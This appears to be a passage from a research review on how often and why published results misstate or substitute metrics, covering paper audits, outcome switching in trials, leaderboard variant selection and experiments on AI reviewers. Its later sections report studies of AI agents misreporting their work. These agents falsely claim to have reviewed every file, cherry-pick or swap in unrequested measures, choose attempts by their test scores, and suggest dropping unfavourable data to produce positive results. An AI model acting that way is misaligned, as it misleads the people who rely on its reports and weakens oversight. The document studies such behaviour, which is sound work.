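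Of the 2,456 results, 262 (10.7%) failed the test, 1,479 passed, and 715 were reported with too little information to check. Sixteen of the 49 papers had at least one result that failed. A failure doesn't show the cause, since a mistyped digit and a wrong label can produce the same contradiction.

The tool also misses many substitutions. It allows for small rounding differences, so a minor mix-up can pass. An unequal comparison passes too, because each score in it is correct.

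But some of the 262 may be false alarms. *mlscorecheck* (2023), which presents a competing tool, points out that DConfusion ignores averaging. Researchers often split their data into several parts, score each part and report the average, which need not fit any single table. Baygin and colleagues reproduced the problem with invented data, and correct averages looked inconsistent only if the checker treated them as scores from one pooled test. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) concludes that a contradiction means either the scores or the checker's assumptions about the experiment are wrong.

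*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar rate in medical imaging, where Fazekas and Kovács found inconsistent scores in about 30% of 100 highly cited papers.

Destefanis and colleagues also examined a random sample of 101 bug-prediction papers from 2019 to 2023. They found 427 issues, and only one paper had none. The nine types of issue they looked for include paywalls and missing links to code, but not mislabelled metrics. Their count of which measures the papers reported is more useful here. Of the 97 papers that tested classifiers, 61 reported an F1 score and only 43 reported precision, so at least 18 gave F1 without precision. Anyone who wants to quote the precision of those systems has to calculate it, and may be tempted to quote the F1 score instead.

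People who count errors make them too. Shepperd and colleagues write at one point that 22 of 35 papers contain errors, but according to their own table, three of the 22 are not among the 35. The correct figure, which they give elsewhere, is 22 of 49. (It includes papers with statistical errors as well as inconsistent scores.)

### A language model checks 2,500 papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a much larger count on random samples of papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and from the journal TMLR. OpenAI's GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. In a second pass, the same model removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that might change a result or mislead a typical reader.

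The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and the number rose over time at all three venues.

| Venue | Flagged mistakes per paper, earliest year | Flagged mistakes per paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 |

The increase also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, so longer appendices don't explain all of it. But the researchers report only one precision figure for all years, so we can't rule out that the checker raises more false alarms on newer papers.

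To measure precision, the researchers reviewed 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. All 60 papers had at least one flag marked as potentially serious, so precision may differ in other papers. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Multiplying the 4.66 flagged mistakes per paper by the precision and dividing by the recall gives a rough estimate of 6.5 real mistakes per paper. The estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

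Most of these mistakes are unrelated to metric substitution. Formulas and proofs account for 54.0%, and wrong cross-references for 5.3%. A mislabelled score could fall under tables and figures (9.3%), which includes contradictions between a table and the text, or under mistakes in the text (31.4%). These two categories together come to about 1.9 flags per paper, but they also cover wrong captions, wrong definitions and much else. One paper, for example, gives the number of training steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. The checker was told not to comment on experimental design, so it would probably not flag an unequal comparison with accurate labels.

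The paper's abstract contains a metric substitution of its own. It says the checker "can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes", but that figure is the share of proposed fixes that were correct. According to the body of the paper, the researchers looked at 240 confirmed mistakes. The checker proposed fixes for 207 of them, and 157 of those fixes were correct. It therefore proposed correct fixes for 65.4% of the mistakes, about 10 points less than the abstract claims. This error is easy to make by accident when shortening a paragraph to a sentence.

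The checker flagged at least one possible mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Reporting that 99.2% of AI papers contain mistakes would treat unconfirmed flags as confirmed errors.

### Test conditions that disappear from abstracts

Abstracts often omit information that readers need to interpret a score. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclose in the full text whether reasoning was switched on, and 2.2% disclose it in the abstract.

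Abstracts are short, so leaving out a setting isn't necessarily a mistake, and Gringras and Salahshoor do not judge any individual claim to be wrong. Their figures measure how often the conditions exist for a label to be lost when a claim is copied. The resulting errors would often make AI look worse, because the typical paper tested models well behind the best ones available. For example, a study of an old model with no tools could lead to a headline about what AI can't do.

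*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. Language models scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how far it went beyond its paper's evidence. The share of claims counted as overstated would depend on the cut-off chosen. The sample is also unusual because it includes only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score.

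Loose reporting predates chatbots. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sampled 200 papers from language and computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a model. Most gave single figures without error bars. Phrases like "significantly better" were fairly common, but most papers reported no statistical test that would justify "significantly". Many popular measures, including F1, also don't show which kind of error a system makes.

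### Citations that misstate their source

Medical researchers have studied how often a cited source fails to support the claim attached to it. The latest meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), combines 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. (A "quotation" here means any claim with a citation, even if it doesn't repeat the source's words.) It estimates that 16.9% of quotations contain an error and 8.0% contain a major one, which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all.

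One of the minor errors closely resembles metric substitution. A paper referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The 16.9% also includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another study. The claim may well be true in such cases. Results vary widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

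Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had put the total error rate at 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The difference between that figure and 16.9% comes from the denominator. Papers cite each reference about 1.6 times on average, and some studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references instead of the number of quotations. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had already found that dividing by quotations lowers the estimate. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 result by quotations, it fell to 17.0%. They found no sign that quotation accuracy had improved since the 1980s.

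They suggest that theirs may be among the last estimates barely affected by AI writing tools, which may add errors of their own. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write and check research papers. When the agents audited a paper written by an earlier version of the system, they found that all nine references existed, but one had the wrong year and the paper had misdescribed two others. None of the errors affected a number, so the system's automatic number check could not have caught them. A single paper can't provide a rate, but it shows that figures and descriptions of their sources need separate checks.

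### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Among errors similar to metric substitution, outcome switching in clinical trials has been counted best. Before a trial begins, investigators are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, including a primary outcome that serves as the main test of the treatment. In outcome switching, they publish different outcomes without saying so. Readers then mistake the published results for those of the planned test, even though the numbers can all be genuine.

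The COMPare project checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy between planned and reported outcomes. Openly declared changes counted as correct reporting. Trial authors added an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial, and they correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones.

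The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals endorsed the reporting standard that the trials had broken. Goldacre and colleagues published their coding sheets for anyone to check, and they know of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they recorded.

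Later work gives a lower but still substantial rate for primary outcomes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 earlier investigations of 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of the investigations did not record whether the authors had disclosed the change, so the estimate may include disclosed changes.

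A smaller set of investigations recorded whether discrepancies favoured statistically significant results, which authors usually hope for. Between 49% and 66% of the discrepancies did. The low end of that range is about what chance would produce if each discrepancy were equally likely to help or hurt. Errors that help may be somewhat more common than errors that hurt, but there are clearly many of both.

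The type of discrepancy also varies. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease. The most common type, found in 32 trials, was measuring the outcome at a different time from the one registered. Chouldechova and colleagues use a similar mismatch, comparing two-year with three-year survival, to explain unequal AI tests. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* covers a broader sample, in which 130 of 389 trials had changed a primary outcome. Only 17 of those 130 had changed the timing, while about half had left out the registered outcome or no longer labelled it as primary.

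Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, found major changes to primary outcomes in 26 of 54 trials (48.1%), a much higher rate. They compared the first and latest versions of each registry entry, whereas COMPare compared published papers with the original plan, so the difference doesn't show that switching has become more common since 2015.

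### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Shepperd and colleagues count inconsistent results, Bianchi and colleagues count flagged mistakes, and Goldacre and colleagues count trials, so their rates cannot be meaningfully averaged. The table shows that even one study can support two very different headlines.

| Study | A low figure | A high figure |
|---|---|---|
| Shepperd and colleagues | 11% of all results are inconsistent | 46% of the papers with enough detail to check contain an inconsistent result |
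| Bianchi and colleagues | 27% of papers have a flag marked as potentially serious | 99% of papers have a flag of any kind |
| Baethge and Jergas | 8% of quotations have a major error | 17% of quotations have an error of any kind |
| Goldacre and colleagues | 19% of trials left out a planned primary outcome | 87% of trials had an undeclared discrepancy of any kind |

Outcome switching is also easier to count than metric substitution, because a registry shows what the investigators planned. AI developers have no general duty to register their tests in advance, so an auditor has to work from whatever tables and footnotes they publish.

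Estimating the rate directly would require a fairly large sample. If 2% of the claims in model reports were substitutions (an invented figure), an auditor would have to check 149 random claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one substitution. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would require about 750 claims.

Software could help count errors, but rare errors are hard to count automatically. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare planned outcomes with later registry entries in 150 trials. The system found 97% of the outcomes that had changed, and 95% of the outcomes it flagged really had changed. However, about 84% of all the outcomes had changed, so flagging every outcome would have been right 84% of the time. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged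 roughly a quarter of the unchanged outcomes.

Suppose a checker with the same recall and false positive rate read 1,000 claims, 20 of which were substitutions. It would flag about 280 claims, and because substitutions are rare, most of the flagged claims would not contain one. Someone who used the share of flagged claims as the error rate would report about 28% instead of 2%.

### Why public cases are a poor guide

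Goldacre and colleagues could calculate a rate because they took every trial from a fixed set of journals and weeks. The public AI cases came to light when OpenAI employees objected to a rival's chart, a journalist compared archived copies of a launch page, and Stein-Perlman picked out examples that he called "cherry-picked". Nobody counted how many accurate claims the same companies had published, so these cases can't be used to calculate an error rate.

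Famous companies are probably overrepresented among these cases because more people read their reports and their rivals have a reason to check them. Flattering errors are probably overrepresented too, since critics have little reason to complain when a company undersells its model. In an invented example, if developers made 200 substitutions, half of them flattering, and critics noticed 40 of the flattering ones but only 5 of the others, 89% of the known cases would be flattering, compared with 50% of all cases. No one has measured how strong either effect is for AI claims.

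The clinical trial data give some reason to doubt that companies, the most visible offenders, are the worst. The 2023 meta-analysis found that industry-funded studies were between 0.61 and 0.91 times as likely as other studies to contain an outcome discrepancy. Forbes and colleagues likewise found that industry-funded sleep trials had lower odds of a major change to a primary outcome. Drug companies work under rules that AI developers don't face, so the same may not be true of AI.

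## Why it happens: evidence on motive, habit and accident

A count of errors doesn't show why people make them. An author may report a flattering measure because it benefits them, because everyone in the field uses it, because it seems to be the right one, or by mistake. These explanations predict different patterns of error.

### Four explanations and what they predict

A higher score helps a company sell its model and a researcher get a paper accepted. The review *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) argues that rewarding novelty over rigour can lead researchers to inflate their claims, and notes that they may report only the best of many test runs. If reward is the main cause, we would expect most substitutions to make the authors' results look better, and authors to switch measures when a different one starts to give more favourable results.

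If habit is the cause, authors should keep using the usual measure even when it makes their results look worse. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of papers on systems that write text, found that authors gave a reason of their own for less than 13% of the metrics they used. For about 10% they said they were following earlier work, and for 77% they gave no reason.

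People can also sincerely disagree about the right measure. A programmer who can test 100 candidate programs needs a different measure from a user who sees one suggestion. xAI defended its Grok 3 chart by saying it had used OpenAI's own method. Someone who sincerely prefers a measure should be willing to name it, apply it to rivals too, and commit to it before seeing the results.

Accidents, such as reading from the wrong column, should make a result look worse about as often as they make it look better. But the ones that reach print can still be mostly flattering, because people tend to check a disappointing number more carefully than a pleasing one. Suppose an author makes 100 slips, half of them flattering, and rechecking catches 80% of the unflattering ones but only 20% of the flattering ones. Of the 50 slips that remain, 40 are flattering. A flattering skew in published errors is therefore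 fairly weak evidence of intent.

A dispute about bias in social science may be an example. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who all used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. They reported that the researchers' views on immigration influenced their findings. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found that the result depended on a coding error, which had effectively dropped 80 data points that contradicted it. They attribute the error to an odd way of coding the variables. Someone might well have looked for the error if it had instead dropped 80 data points that supported the result.

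Accident alone can't explain which outcomes clinical trials fully report. According to *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, the odds of being fully reported were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for statistically significant outcomes as for non-significant ones. (If researchers fully reported half of their non-significant outcomes, these odds ratios would mean that they fully reported 69% to 82% of the significant ones.) Random omissions would affect both kinds equally. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) likewise found an unusually high share of positive results in a random sample of papers on solving fluid equations with machine learning. It suggests that researchers may leave many failures unpublished or present them as successes.

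### An experiment that separates reward from habit

In real cases, the usual measure is often also the one that makes the results look better. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* avoided this overlap by controlling which measure looked better. The experiment used two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out research projects from plan to finished paper. Both received an invented task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, and two invented measures of success. One measure gives extra weight to strings with many different shapes, and the other to strings with many different colours.

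The researchers then mislabelled some of the test data to lower one measure more than the other. The gap was 3 to 5 points with a simple baseline model. They also varied which measure the instructions listed first and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the results for Agent Laboratory.

| Listed first | Looked worse | Runs reporting only the shape measure | Runs reporting both |
|---|---|---|---|
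| Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 |
| Shape | Colour | 10 | 0 |
| Colour | Shape | 0 | 10 |
| Colour | Colour | 3 | 7 |

Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, whether that measure looked better or worse. Its logs show that it made the choice while planning, before it had any results. In the three runs in the bottom row, the system left out the measure that looked worse, which fits the reward explanation, but three runs out of ten, compared with none in the row above, could easily be chance.

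Of the 20 papers in which the colour measure looked worse, 13 reported only the better-looking measure. In ten of those 13, the system would have reported the same measure if the results had been reversed, but all 13 would look like cherry-picking to a critic who saw only these 20 papers.

The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs and only the shape measure in two. In both of those, the shape measure looked worse. In the other 16 it reported neither and used measures nobody had asked for, such as the F1 score, the training loss or one it invented. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse by either system. But if a hurried reader mistook one of those F1 scores for the requested accuracy, the result would still be a metric substitution.

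### How picking the best result flatters without intent

The same researchers also tested how the systems decide which of several attempts to report. They took 20 projects with five attempts each, ordered so that better training results came with better test scores. Each system's internal scoring function then picked the most promising attempt. In a second version, the researchers reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. Each system made 200 picks per version.

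| Attempt picked | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst attempt in the original version, but picked it 49% of the time when that attempt had the best test score. This shows that the test score strongly influences the system's choice. The 49% doesn't indicate how often the system would pick a bad method in practice, because real attempts seldom do badly in training and well on the test.

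Researchers are supposed to keep test data for a final check. If a system uses it to choose between attempts, the reported score becomes a best-of-n score. Suppose a system tries five equally good methods, each correct 70% of the time, on a test of 100 questions. Their scores will vary by luck, and the best of the five will average about 75%. The system can copy that score correctly and call it "test accuracy" with no intent to mislead, even though the score is about 5 points too high.

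Statistical research has the same problem. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave AI coding agents simulated data that contained no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would give a statistically significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. An analyst who reported only the best of many independent tests would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and 41 to reach 88%.

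Gunsilius and colleagues point out that this can happen without a deliberate search, if the analyst looks at the data before settling on an analysis. But they asked for a "compelling" finding, which is something like a motive, so the experiment doesn't separate motive from accident. On a real dataset, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

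### Private variants on a leaderboard

Companies can pick the best of many results too. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. A company could publish the best variant's rating and withdraw the rest.

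Singh and colleagues measured the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of a model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but choosing the highest of many scores exploits that error. LMArena estimated the benefit at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The identical copies had a larger margin of error, about 21 points either way, so the best of 27 such copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

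Much larger figures came from a simulation, and the paper gives two versions. Its summary says that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while the main text says that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants' scores would vary. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not separate choosing a better model from choosing one that scored well by luck. The distinction is fair because, if one variant really is better and the company releases it, users get the better model and its higher rating is mostly deserved.

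Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena argues that fresh votes soon remove the effect of luck, while Singh and colleagues want the site to stop companies from withdrawing scores. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private variants but marks the winning variant's score as preliminary until it has received enough votes after release. Those votes are a fair test because they played no part in choosing the variant.

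Choosing the best variant is deliberate, but a company can do it without realising that the score is inflated. The evidence of intent is more direct for Llama 4's other benchmarks. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun explained his remark about "fudged" results by saying that Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks. Testimony from inside a company is rare, but LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta.

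### Agents that claim work they did not do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents accurately report their own work. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to look for security flaws in a billing service, and to say what the review had covered. Each model did five such tasks, 20 times each. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. For runs that missed a file, another AI model judged whether the agent's report claimed a full review, admitted the gap or didn't mention it.

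The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The last two columns of the table cover only those incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that missed a file | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% |
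| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% |
| All models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% |

The ranking here also depends on the measure. Grok-4.6 looks the most honest if only false claims count, but it didn't mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete runs. Claude Opus 5 has the lowest total across the last two columns, at 59.0%, and GPT-5.6-luna has the highest, at 96.2%.

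The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file, a ratio of 1.8. The paper's discussion section describes the 1.8 as the ratio for missing at least one defect in a run. That is a different measure, and its ratio could be higher or lower.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be to blame. If graders see only a convincing final report, they may reward an agent for claiming to have finished and mark it down for admitting that it hasn't. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they claimed, so training never taught them the difference between claiming to finish a task and finishing it. The experiment didn't test either explanation. OpenAI had earlier blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded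 attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

These rates come from five demanding tasks, which the researchers refined mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The false claims were about which files an agent had read, not about metrics. An agent that wrongly claims to have checked everything could make a metric substitution harder to catch, but the study doesn't show that such an agent would substitute metrics itself.

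### What people say about their own choices

Surveys and interviews provide some evidence about human motives. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and says the true rate is probably higher. It adds that a similar survey would be easy to run in machine learning.

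*Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022) looked more directly at metrics by studying people who build or research systems that generate text. For many of them, existing practices, metrics and data shaped how they tested. The paper suggests this may be partly because of what their audience expects and because they want to compare results with earlier work. According to *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), the study drew on 18 interviews and 61 survey responses, and some participants confused the quality they wanted to measure with the metric for it. Over half (54%) thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. Using more metrics may give a fuller picture of a system, but it also gives people more numbers to mix up or choose from.

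Journals published 23 letters from Goldacre and colleagues accusing clinical researchers of switching outcomes, and 20 teams replied publicly. Some thought it was fine to settle on outcomes after a trial had begun, as long as nobody had yet seen the results. One blamed trial registries for lacking space, although registries set no limit on secondary outcomes. Others said that they hadn't meant to manipulate the findings, or that the changes didn't affect the main result. Goldacre and colleagues found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all the replies. People under criticism have an obvious reason to prefer innocent explanations, but many of these mistakes concerned basic rules, and repeating them in public made the teams look worse. Ignorance of the rules therefore seems a likely cause in at least some cases.

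The wish for a good result is easier to see when people ask an AI system for help. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff run experiments on its products. The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as leaving out data from unfavourable days. One person asked for valid reasons to justify removing a particular date. They may have sincerely wanted a valid reason, but had apparently already decided to remove the date.

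### From agents to authors and companies

Agents don't reproduce human bias very closely. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the immigration data that the 71 teams had analysed. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social programmes had no detectable effect on their average estimates. The human teams opposed to immigration had reported slightly more negative effects than neutral teams, although Auspurg and Brüderl's correction casts doubt on how much researchers' views matter.

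A direct instruction to select the results that best fit the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code. It declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20, although its estimates barely changed. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's shift to missing decision rules. With the instruction, 12 of its 20 plans did not state what would count as support, compared with 9 of 20 without it. Missing rules can't explain the whole shift, because even if all 12 of those runs ended in support, at least six of the eight runs with a stated rule must have too.

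An AI agent has no shares in the company and no career to advance, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how strongly such interests affect people. But a company that reports the best of five noisy test scores will overstate its result just as an agent would, whatever its intentions. An innocent explanation is therefore possible in a given case, but not necessarily likely.

Agents also affect published work directly, because people use them to produce results. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. If an agent swaps in a measure that nobody requested and the author doesn't notice, the author is responsible for a published error that the agent's habit caused.

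Logs from 20 runs show that Agent Laboratory chose its measure before it had any results, so a flattering result could not have been the reason for its choice. Dated test plans and early drafts could provide the same kind of evidence for a company, but none of the company cases described earlier has such a public record.

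## Experiments on reviewers and automatic checks

To measure how many errors a reviewer catches, researchers must already know where the errors are. They usually plant errors in real papers, or build cases with a known answer, and count how many errors the reviewers find. Much of this work tests AI reviewers, which authors and conferences now use on a large scale.

### Auditing with and without the logs

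*The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested whether an AI auditor could recognise metric misuse, such as reporting only the more favourable measure or substituting one that nobody asked for. The researchers gathered 200 projects by AI research systems, half of which contained misuse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project from the paper alone, and again with the logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
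|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| True positive rate | 42% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 29% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance and flagged sound projects slightly more often than flawed ones. A paper that reports one measure looks the same whether its author omitted a second measure or never calculated it, but the logs can show which happened. Access to the logs and code also raised the auditor's detection rate for projects that had reported the best of several test results, from 32% to 67%.

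The researchers created some of the misuse by hand, so naturally occurring cases could be easier or harder to spot. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old, small model. A stronger auditor would probably extract more information from the paper, but it couldn't recover a result that the paper doesn't contain.

### Planted errors

Many errors leave evidence in the paper, for example when the abstract and a table disagree. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to the AI conference ICLR, and kept the evidence against the errors in each manuscript. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They found 22.2% when also told to compare the abstract with the results, and the text with the figures.

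Alharbi changed numbers in the abstract or introduction to contradict the results, and of the errors tested, these were the most like a mislabelled score. In ordinary reviews of the text without figures, Pixtral-Large found 36% of them and Qwen found 1%. Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews found them, which may have helped it. Both models were old by 2026, and newer ones do much better.

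Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be missing. Litvak had turned to deletions because the first set of errors was too easy, so it isn't surprising that some were very hard to spot. The study gives no detection rate for omissions as a group.

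Omissions matter here because many metric substitutions depend on them. For example, an abstract may drop the words "best of 64", or a chart may leave out a rival's score under the same voting method, as xAI's did. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know what should have been reported.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct.

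In a larger test, the share of errors found depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%.

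On the same papers, detailed instructions raised the detection rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 28.8% to 61.0%. The agent wrote 21 multi-line programs to check the papers' claims when given these instructions, and none without them, though it had the same tools. The instructed agent found 91.1% of the numerical errors, which included small mismatches between abstract and text and percentages that added up to more than 100%.

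### Whether a second reviewer helps

Pooling reviews helps only if the reviewers miss different errors. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of the errors will together miss 16% if their catches are independent, but 40% if they catch the same ones. Litvak ran general-purpose models three times each, and the repeats found no additional errors.

Human reviewers have tended to raise different points. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites a 1990 study in which two reviewers of a paper usually had no critical point in common. It also cites *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study of reviews at Nature-family journals in which 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms matched another's. Some of these differences reflect taste more than error, but they suggest one reader misses much of what another would raise. The planted-error studies by Alharbi, Litvak,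 and Zubeldia and colleagues did not give the same papers to human reviewers, so they don't show whether people would catch more.

Reviews of the same paper are becoming more alike. Gusev measured overlap as the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the review that lists fewer. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added 5.5 new problems on average, down from 6.1.

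AI use appears to be part of the reason. Among reviews for 2026 and 2027, pairs that were both flagged by a detector of AI-written text overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged reviews of the same paper. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI undetected.

The overlap is still low enough for a second reviewer to be useful. But Gusev counted criticisms without testing whether they were right, so the figures don't show how many errors the extra reviews catch.

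### Mentioning a wrong number without acting on it

In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested how wrong numbers affect a paper's review score. They changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 recent papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the paper. In other versions, they deleted the same five numbers, or removed the experiments section and every table. Three Claude models reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 100.

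| Reviewer | Points lost, five wrong numbers | Points lost, five numbers deleted | Points lost, all evidence removed | Typical gap between two reviews of the unchanged paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

More than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one of the five wrong values, yet the scores barely changed. A small penalty may be reasonable for a slip the author can easily correct. But Haiku took off almost nothing when a paper had lost all its experiments, which is harder to defend.

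Nguyen and Bagci measured how often reviews quoted a wrong value, although they say that the reviewers "find the errors". A review that repeated the value in its summary without questioning it also counted as quoting it. The share of reviews that noticed something wrong could therefore be well below 90%, and calling the quotation rate a detection rate would be a metric substitution.

The reviewers did better when they could compare two versions of a paper. In a pilot experiment, models given the original paper alongside a version with five wrong numbers preferred the original 88% to 94% of the time.

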